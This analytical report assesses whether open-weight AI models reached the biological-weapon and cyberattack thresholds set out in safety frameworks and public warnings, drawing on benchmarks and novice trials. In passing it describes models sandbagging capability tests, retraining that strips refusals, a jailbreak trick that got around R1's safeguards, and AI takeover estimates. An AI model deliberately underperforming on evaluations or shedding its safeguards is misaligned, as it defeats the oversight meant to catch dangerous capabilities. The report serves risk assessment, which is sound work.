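Seger and colleagues named the loosest level. They were worried about models that do well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often matching or beating a human. To check whether a model meets this description, an evaluator has to decide which tasks to include, which humans to compare it with, and how often it must match or beat them. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 800 tasks out of 1,000, the average professional on 300, and the best specialists on five. It would count as highly capable if compared with the average adult, but would fall far short if compared with the best specialists. They evidently had something beyond the models of 2023 in mind, but a lenient evaluator could have decided that GPT-4 already qualified.

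A more serious problem is that a model's general ability may not match how dangerous it is. Seger and colleagues pointed out that researchers had shown how ordinary drug-discovery software could help design chemical weapons. That software could do little else. A model could also match lawyers, accountants and translators while knowing almost no virology. The paper's other level, Anthropic's safety level 3 of 2023, relates more directly to harm because it compares the risk of catastrophic misuse with and without the model. Researchers can test this experimentally, although someone still has to decide how large an increase counts as "substantial".

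Gopal and colleagues set their threshold at the point where free access does more harm than good. No test of a model can find that point, because it depends on the benefits of openness as well as the model's capabilities. Amodei's 2023 level, a system that fills in all the missing steps of a biological attack, is easier to check, because an evaluator could in principle list those steps and test each one. But publishing the list would reveal some of the information the test is meant to protect, so outsiders would largely have to trust the result.

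### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

None of the 22 warnings in the count gave a numerical probability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a numerical estimate in a 2025 post, soon after Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4. He considered models capable enough to significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing such models with open weights would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation.

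"In expectation" means an average over everything that might happen. In nearly every year the extra deaths would be few or none, and in a very rare year there would be tens of millions. Greenblatt compared this with a world where nobody publishes such a model and the closed ones have good safeguards. The figure therefore covers the first open model to reach the level, and a second or third of the same ability would add much less.

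He started from COVID-19, which he said killed around 30 million people, and judged that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percent. An increase of 0.1 percent would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percent, which is a larger increase than "somewhat more" than 0.1 percent suggests.

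Greenblatt did not show the missing step, but he said the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events pull the average far above the typical case. Suppose nine in ten engineered pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 700 million. The average would be 97 million, and 0.1 percent of that is 97,000. A rise of 0.2 percent and an average of 50 million would give 100,000. He also thought that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. His two figures are compatible, but the larger figure depends on unstated assumptions about the worst cases and is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. He called it quite uncertain because so much depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are, though he understood that experts in the field had similar estimates.

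At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of openness were worth that much. To match that cost, they would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1 to 1 percent compared with offering the same model as a service.

Greenblatt nevertheless thought that such a release was probably justified, because he was more afraid of AI systems taking control from humans. He put the chance of that at roughly 30 percent, and the expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity. With about eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open weights lowered that number by one part in 16,000, they would save 100,000 lives in expectation, enough to offset a year of the biological risk. Offsetting five years would take a reduction of one part in 3,200. Greenblatt expected open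 weights to help because outside researchers could retrain and inspect the models, and because the public would see what AI could do.

Greenblatt's argument is weak here because nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction. He acknowledged that open weights might also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thought was probably bad. If that harm slightly outweighed the benefit, the release would add to both kinds of death. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep the largest models closed for a while and researchers would lose little. Greenblatt's case needs an answer to this objection, but neither side had much evidence about which models researchers used.

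Despite the arithmetic, he would not campaign for such releases, because he expected them to kill many people for an uncertain gain. He thought a company that decided on its own to make one would be acting aggressively. But he thought people who mainly feared an AI takeover should not campaign against them. He wanted developers to remove virology from the training data and support screening of synthetic DNA orders. He expected open release to become harmful overall once models could, for example, speed up AI progress by perhaps half, survive and copy themselves without human help, or greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons.

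### OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's ASL-3

Developers' safety frameworks define capability levels most precisely, though companies wrote these frameworks mainly to decide which safeguards their own models need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels in each field it covers.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A model is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human involvement. OpenAI linked "High" to more frequent attacks of familiar kinds and "Critical" to possibly millions of deaths.

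OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. Comparing every new model with this fixed baseline keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed. But a model can be rated "High" even though its release adds almost no risk, if an equally helpful model is already available to download. The rating is therefore a poor trigger for a warning about a particular release, though it is a good one for a warning about what open models can do in total.

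In cybersecurity, the "High" level includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical" includes finding and building working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help. Mowshowitz's fear of exploits for essentially all software is much closer to "Critical".

Anthropic's terms have changed since Seger and colleagues borrowed them. In 2023, level 3 described a kind of model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), "ASL" standards were sets of protective measures, and a separate capability threshold determined when a model needed them. The ASL-3 threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this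 sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

The two companies' levels are similar, and Greenblatt took his from Anthropic's. Anthropic's wording covers more of an attack because it includes spreading a pathogen, which a person who can grow one may still fail to do. Neither company's definition includes a number. One model could raise novices' success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a tenfold increase, while another could raise it from 20 to 30 percent, which adds far more successful people. It isn't obvious which of them gives "meaningful" or "significant" help.

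The definitions also change. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026. The May 2026 version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Tying a warning to a company's level therefore requires specifying the version.

### What "could not rule out" means

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold, but it did not report that the model had done so. The "ASL-3" label is therefore poor evidence that a model has reached the threshold. The precaution is still sensible as safety policy, since waiting for proof could mean waiting until someone has misused the model.

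If a company adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10 percent chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, as many as nine in ten of the models it protects could be below that threshold. A critic therefore can't assume that all of these models were dangerous and cite the absence of a catastrophe as evidence against the warnings, since it's possible that none of them crossed the threshold. It is also a mistake to conclude that a model is below the threshold because nobody has shown that it is above it. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that OpenAI's closed model o3, with skilled prompting, could substantially help amateurs, and he knew of no public test that could settle the matter.

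This grey area may get larger. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Biology has the same difficulty, because the easy tests stop being informative once models pass them. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach "High". Tests of knowledge do not measure access to laboratories and sensitive materials, which OpenAI said was still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

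### DeepSeek's release tiers

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open weights. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that comes close to doing so. The Chinese news outlet Guancha reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the file was gone from the company's website by the next day, but users had saved copies.

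The policy has separate approvals for online services and for published weights. DeepSeek would assign each candidate model a tier in each of four fields: cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The conditions below are as reported in Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) and ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

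| Tier | The model's level in a field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | Comparison with "red lines"; protective measures, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; a staged release considered; approval by an ethics committee |
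| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless the comparison shows a documented safety margin below the red lines; committee approval |

These tiers are relative, so an evaluator can apply them fairly easily by giving several models the same test and seeing which does best. But if the strongest open model could already help a novice make a pathogen, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one as L1, with the lightest checks. Each such release might add little risk, but the NTIA's point that one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another would still apply. According to Cheng, DeepSeek would record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to risk, which might reveal a gradual build-up, but L1 does not include a comparison with red lines that could stop it.

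The red lines are the absolute part of the policy. Guancha reported that DeepSeek based them on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which describes each risk by its setting, the source of the threat and the abilities that make it possible. The policy relies on expert judgement and has no fixed numerical limits, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, and DeepSeek did not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders could often work out a model's tier, but not whether an L3 model was safe enough to publish.

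DeepSeek's tests without guardrails would leave out the filters on its online service, because those filters don't come with the weights. Seger and colleagues had wanted testers to also retrain the model, as an attacker could.

### Four ways to measure a level

Training compute is the easiest measure to use, because a developer can calculate it before training starts and the result is hard to dispute. But the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model could be trained for $450,000. Part of that drop came from cheaper chips, and the rest came from better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations needed. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models every year. It also misses small specialised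 models and can't show whether a large one has learned any virology.

Expert question sets test how well a model answers specialist questions. In 2025, several closed models outscored expert virologists on one such set, the Virology Capabilities Test. Evaluators can also give the questions to people and measure how much a model improves their answers. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o, testing experts and novices on questions about creating a biological threat and using scoring guides designed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Such tests are quick to repeat with each new model. They are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't teach the work, while a beginner helped by a model that can answer them may still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI rated a later model, o1-preview, below "High" because, it said,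 models could not replace hands-on laboratory skill.

A low score can mislead if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

Trials with novices come closest to what OpenAI, Anthropic and Greenblatt described. Researchers give some beginners the model and others only the older tools, assign both groups harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind, and count who succeeds. The main difficulty is that these trials need many participants. If 5 percent of novices succeed without the model and 10 percent with it, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Gopal and colleagues had 17 participants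 in total. When a small trial finds no significant difference, the model may still have helped.

These trials also take time, so a better model may be released before the results are published. The volunteers differ from determined attackers, who may have months to work, and no ethical trial can include every step from the first idea to an attack in a crowded place. OpenAI's baseline is also hard to reproduce, because the comparison group should have only the tools available in 2021, and search engines now show AI-written answers above their results.

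Forecasters can consider what the other measures leave out, such as how many people want to cause a pandemic, whether they could get the materials, and how well defences would work. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 is a judgement of this kind. But forecasters may share mistaken assumptions, and they rarely get feedback on events this unusual, since even a long period without one would hardly test an estimated yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Two forecasters can also agree that a model helps amateurs but differ a hundredfold on how many people would die, so their estimates are most useful when they separate how likely a model is to be above the level from how many deaths would follow if it were.

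For most of the biological warnings, a trial with novices is the best way to measure whether a model has the capability described, but whether catastrophe would follow remains a matter of judgement. The cyberattack warnings of April 2026 are easier to check because they named an existing model that testers can compare with others.

| Warning or policy | Level | Best available measure |
|---|---|---|
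| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Matches or beats humans at many cognitive tasks; Anthropic's level 3 of 2023 | Broad tests for the first; for the second, trials with and without the model |
| Amodei in the Senate, 2023 | Fills in all the missing steps of a biological attack | Expert tests of each step, then trials with novices |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Free access does more harm than good | Forecasters' judgement only |
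| NTIA, 2024 | Gives more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet does | Trials with novices, with an internet-only group |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Significantly helps amateurs make biological weapons | Trials with novices for the level; forecasters for the deaths |
| OpenAI's "High" in biology, 2025 | Enables novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Trials with novices, with a group limited to older tools |
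| Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3, 2025 | Significantly helps people with basic training create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Trials with novices for making them; expert judgement for the rest |
| Anthropic, Mowshowitz and Wiblin, April 2026 | The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview | The same hacking tests on Mythos and the open model |
| Amodei, July 2026 | Fails tests for dangerous capabilities | None until someone sets a pass mark |
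| DeepSeek's L3, December 2026 | Equals the leading closed models in any of four fields | Side-by-side tests in each field; expert judgement for the safety margin |

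## Did the open models of 2025 reach the biological level?

By the end of 2025, anyone could download a model that answered written questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses better than a typical specialist. Most of the biological thresholds require more than that, because they concern whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. Nobody has established whether any open-weight model of 2025 could do so.

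### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open release by testing how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that developers were testing the wrong version of the model, since attackers can retrain it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to make the larger of its two models as dangerous as a capable attacker could.

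They imagined attackers with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, with little loss of general ability. They then gave it extra training in biology and let it search the web.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level for biology. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on questions about knowledge that experts rarely write down, and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The retrained gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on long written answers about biological threats, but scored below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

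The retrained model was generally the most capable open model, though mostly by small margins. It was roughly level with Kimi K2 on unwritten knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, on protocols. On the long written answers, Wallace and colleagues could not reliably distinguish it from those two models or from Qwen3 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It had a clear lead only on a new troubleshooting test. On SecureBio's tests, it was about three to five points ahead of R1-0528 with web access.

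OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. This strengthens the conclusion that the release added little.

The timing of the release also affected that conclusion. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during the study, had already reached a level in biology similar to that of gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a series of small advances like this one could add up.

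### How far to trust a developer's study of its own model

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, chose most of the tests, and had written the definition of "High". But few outsiders could have matched its training methods, and SecureBio's tests gave a partial outside check. Only modest gains from a serious attempt to make a model dangerous are better evidence of its limits than a low score on an ordinary test.

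It is still evidence only about that attempt. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their data sets were small and their tools simple. An attacker might also gain something by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training, which cut several biology data sets by about half. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. This suggests that restoring the texts would not help an attacker much and that removing them had given little protection.

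The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on o3, because a model that does worse than o3 is below "High" only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly. Ryan Greenblatt had estimated about a 35 percent chance that o3 could substantially help amateurs. If it could, it is not very reassuring that a downloadable model came close to it. The study is much stronger evidence that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download than that gpt-oss was safe.

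### Scores from outside the company

o3's results were already striking. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety had built the Virology Capabilities Test with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Its 322 questions are about practical problems in the laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that experts with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8 percent, and it beat 94 percent of the experts when each faced the same questions.

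Government testers have published much less about open models' knowledge of biology. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several open models of 2025 on general science. One of its tests was GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | Weights | GPQA score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 86.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 83.8 |
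| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 79.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 71.2 |

Three of these open models scored higher on GPQA than Claude Opus 4, the closed model that Anthropic had released with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. This does not show that they were as capable in biology, because general science scores are evidently a poor guide to the biology that matters here. gpt-oss came last on GPQA, ten points behind R1-0528, yet the two were close on OpenAI's biology tests.

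CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) included questions about sensitive biology, but it scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 (2026) covered only hacking.

The fullest set of biology scores comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection AI compared its open model, Beam, with 12 others on SecureBio's tests. The table compares the results with those of experts and of closed models from 2025. The 2025 figures for the pathogen and molecular biology tests come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

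| Test | Experts | Closed models of 2025 | Open models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 22 | 43.8 (o3) | Best: 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31 | 41.1 (average) | 48.3 to 61 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33 | 49.2 (best) | 43.2 to 59.3 |
| World-Class Biology | 14 | No figure | Best: 47.9 (Kimi K3) |

All figures are percentages. Small differences between the columns mean little, because SecureBio has revised some of its question sets and Reflection AI used only the virology questions without images. But gpt-oss, available since August 2025, was one of the 13 models, so it scored at least 48 percent on questions about dangerous human pathogens. A score of 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert on questions chosen to match the expert's own field. This comparison is the best public evidence that an open model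 of 2025 had expert-level written knowledge.

Reflection AI had an interest in high scores for its rivals, because they made its own release look less important. But it did not write the tests, and the gap between the models and the experts is too large for a few points of favouritism to explain.

SecureBio has also given models practical tasks on a computer, such as planning how to assemble a piece of viral DNA. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, leading models matched or beat biologists with PhDs when the procedure was well documented, but the results were more mixed when the task needed biological creativity. By late 2026, 11 of the 13 open models that Reflection AI tested had solved each problem in a small set of DNA design tasks at least once in three attempts.

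### What novices achieved with a model

A model that knows virology may still be little help to a novice. Researchers have since tested this with the comparison groups that the Llama 2 hackathon lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial.

| Trial | Participants and groups | Main result | 95 percent interval |
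|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: laboratory work | 77 with closed models and the internet, 76 with the internet only | 5.2 percent against 6.6 percent finished the core tasks | Ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues: work on a computer | 57 people, with closed models or with the internet only | About 17 percent against 5 percent correct | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
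| Reflection AI: a written plan | 10 with Kimi K3, 10 with Beam | Mean scores of 6.6 and 0.4, median of zero in both groups | None given |

Hong and colleagues recruited people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests.

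Only four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks, but the models seemed to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

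When the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

The trial was too small to rule out a serious effect. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, the upper end of the interval implies that 17 percent would succeed with AI.

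Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer benefit in work done entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, worked on longer problems either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

Accuracy rose from about 5 percent for novices without AI to just over 17 percent for novices with it, or about three and a half times as many correct answers. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for experts and 5.1 percent for novices without AI.

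The result was different on one long virology task, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58.2 percent and the group with AI scored 53.4 percent, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed most of the models' advantage. If so, models help novices partly by helping them find the right source, which is close to what critics of the 2023 research papers had argued.

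Both of these trials used closed models. Reflection AI tested open ones by asking people without scientific training to spend five hours writing a laboratory plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85 percent of that group's total.

Reflection AI's trial can't support its conclusion that neither model offers novices material help. The trial had no comparison group working without a model, so it didn't measure how much the models helped. One success among ten people also doesn't show that success is rare, since the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The published method doesn't mention removing either model's safeguards, which an attacker would probably do. The trial does suggest that most people with no background in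 science couldn't get a usable plan from these models in an afternoon.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure what a model knows, while the laboratory trial measured what beginners could do with a model's help. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, but a beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details matter or what to ask. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task. An expert might have noticed these errors, but participants with AI requested the right materials no more often than those without it.

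Users fail to benefit from much of a model's ability even when the task involves no laboratory work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 25.3 percent on the molecular biology test, while the best model working alone scored 49.2 percent, so the novices would often have scored higher by copying the model's answer.

Some laboratory skills are also hard to explain in words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because keeping cells free of contamination is easier to learn by watching someone do it. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, so the participants' problem wasn't simply that they asked too few questions.

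In a long task, a model can clearly help with one step and barely change the share of people who finish. Suppose AI makes people 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells, roughly as in the trial, and has no effect on the later steps. The share who finish everything would then rise from 6.6 percent to about 8.2 percent, and researchers would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. But if a better model gets people past the step where nearly everyone fails, the share who finish could jump.

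*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that test scores can also mislead because models may have seen similar questions in training, and because developers can tune a model to do well on a test without improving the ability behind it. The laboratory trial may have understated how much AI can help, since participants had only a four-hour introduction to using it and more practised users might have got more out of it. But they also started with a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

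Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about skilled attackers than about novices. In exercises by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. A trained virologist can recognise a bad answer, so high test scores may be a better guide to how much a model helps an expert than to how much it helps a beginner.

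### When should open models have reached the level?

The lag between closed and open models gives another estimate. If closed models reached the biological level in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and open models trailed by six to ten months, then open models would have reached it between November 2025 and March 2026. The open models of summer 2025, including gpt-oss, would have fallen short, Kimi K2 Thinking might just have reached the level in November, and GLM-5.2 would have passed it by June 2026.

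The answer depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones and when closed models reached the threshold. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models had trailed by about four months since January, though the estimate used a generous definition of catching up. The starting date is even less certain, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI still described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

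| Closed models reach the level | Lag | Open models reach the level |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 4 months | September 2025 |
| May 2025 | 6 to 10 months | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| December 2025 | 6 to 10 months | June to October 2026 |

AISI compares open and closed models on hacking, and the lag it measures there may not apply to biology. To break into a network, a model has to carry out a long series of actions by itself, while a biology question mostly tests knowledge and reasoning, where open models have caught up faster. In the CAISI tests, Kimi K2 Thinking beat Claude Opus 4 by five points on GPQA but trailed it by 16 points on one of the hacking tests. R1-0528 came out in the same month as Claude Opus 4 and also beat it on GPQA, so there was hardly any lag on that test.

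Someone planning an attack may prefer a slightly weaker model that cooperates to a stronger one that refuses. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, reported that R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, against 8 percent for the American models it was compared with. For an attacker, that would make the lag between open and closed models shorter than the measured one. But nearly 90 percent of the participants who had AI in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards on closed models, so in 2025 open models may have had little advantage for questions that have legitimate uses.

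The results of 2026 are consistent with open models lagging closed ones only briefly in written knowledge. The retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests about four months after o3 came out, and GLM-5.2 has since scored well above o3's original result in virology. Closed models have also improved, and in April 2026 SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had the highest virology score of any model it had tested. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had called "on the cusp" six months earlier.

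None of this confirms that open models have reached the biological level, because that level depends on what novices can do. In the laboratory trial, people with access to models including Claude Opus 4 finished the core tasks no more often than people without access. The trial was too small to prove that May 2025 is the wrong starting date, but its results don't support that date.

### The record of attacks

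Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to an open-weight model. Transformer wrote in early 2026 that no AI-enabled attack of any kind had taken place.

The known cases of possible misuse involved closed models. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted five instances since December in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic saw the cases as a sign that states of concern were doing research with both peaceful and military uses, and were routinely getting around its access controls. It did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

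Finding five cases on a closed model and none on open ones does not show that open models are safer. Anthropic could see what its customers asked, but if someone asked a downloaded model the same questions, there would probably be no record.

A biological attack would be harder to miss, but attacks are so rare that a short period without one is weak evidence about what the models can do. One researcher told the publication Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year, and hardly any of them ever attack anyone, so a lack of expertise can't be the only thing preventing attacks.

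Suppose attempts normally happen at random about once every five years. The chance of none in the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026 is about 77 percent. If open models had doubled the rate of attempts, the chance would still be about 59 percent. The absence of an attack therefore favours "no change" over "twice as many attempts" by only about 1.3 to 1.

### A verdict for each threshold

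Below, "reached" means published tests show the ability, "not reached" means they show a clear shortfall, and "not shown" means the evidence would fit either answer. Many verdicts for 2025 are based on gpt-oss, because no other open model of that year went through a comparable study.

| Level | Open models of 2025 | Open models by December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, 2023: a "personal amoral virologist advisor" | Reached, for written advice | Reached, for written advice | gpt-oss outscored typical experts on pathogen questions, and retraining removed its refusals |
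| Seger and colleagues, 2023: a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | Not shown | Not shown | No adequate trial has compared novices with an open model and novices without one |
| Amodei, 2023: fills in all the missing steps of a biological attack | Not reached by gpt-oss, not shown for others | Not shown | The retrained gpt-oss was worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols |
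| Gopal and colleagues, 2023: free access does more harm than good | Not shown | Not shown | No test of a model can weigh the harms of openness against its benefits |
| NTIA, 2024: more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet gives | Not shown | Not shown | Closed models beat the internet on written tasks, but the laboratory result was inconclusive |
| Greenblatt, 2025, and Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3: significant help for people with basic training | Not shown | Not shown | The closed models of mid-2025 gave no clear advantage in finishing laboratory work, and the trial was too small to rule one out |
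| OpenAI's "High", 2025: enables novices to create known threats | Not reached by gpt-oss, not shown for others | Not shown | OpenAI's own rating, which depends on its rating of o3 |
| Amodei, July 2026: fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Not shown | Not shown | Nobody has set a pass mark |
| DeepSeek's L3, December 2026, in biology: equals the leading closed models | Not reached by gpt-oss, not shown for others | Not shown | OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in July 2025 and placed gpt-oss below that level |

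## Did open models reach the cyberattack level, and what followed?

By the end of August 2026, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model nearly as good at writing attacks on software as Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that prompted the April warnings. Attacks using AI increased that autumn. Nothing reported by early December amounted to a catastrophe, and accounts of the attacks rarely identify the model used.

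### The open models of 2025

AISI tested the hacking abilities of open models released between January and September 2025 and found them 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. An open model from September 2025 was therefore about as good at hacking as the best closed models were between November 2024 and March 2025.

This left open models well short of OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity, which includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model from June 2026, got stuck partway through an undefended simulated network. It is very unlikely that any open model from 2025 could have done better against real defences, let alone reached OpenAI's "Critical" level.

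The warnings of 2023 to 2025 were so vague about cyberattacks that researchers had little else to check. Hardly anyone had claimed that the open models of 2025 could shut down a country's power or payment systems, though these results would count heavily against such a claim.

### Four to seven months behind

The gap had narrowed by July 2026, when AISI estimated that two newer open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

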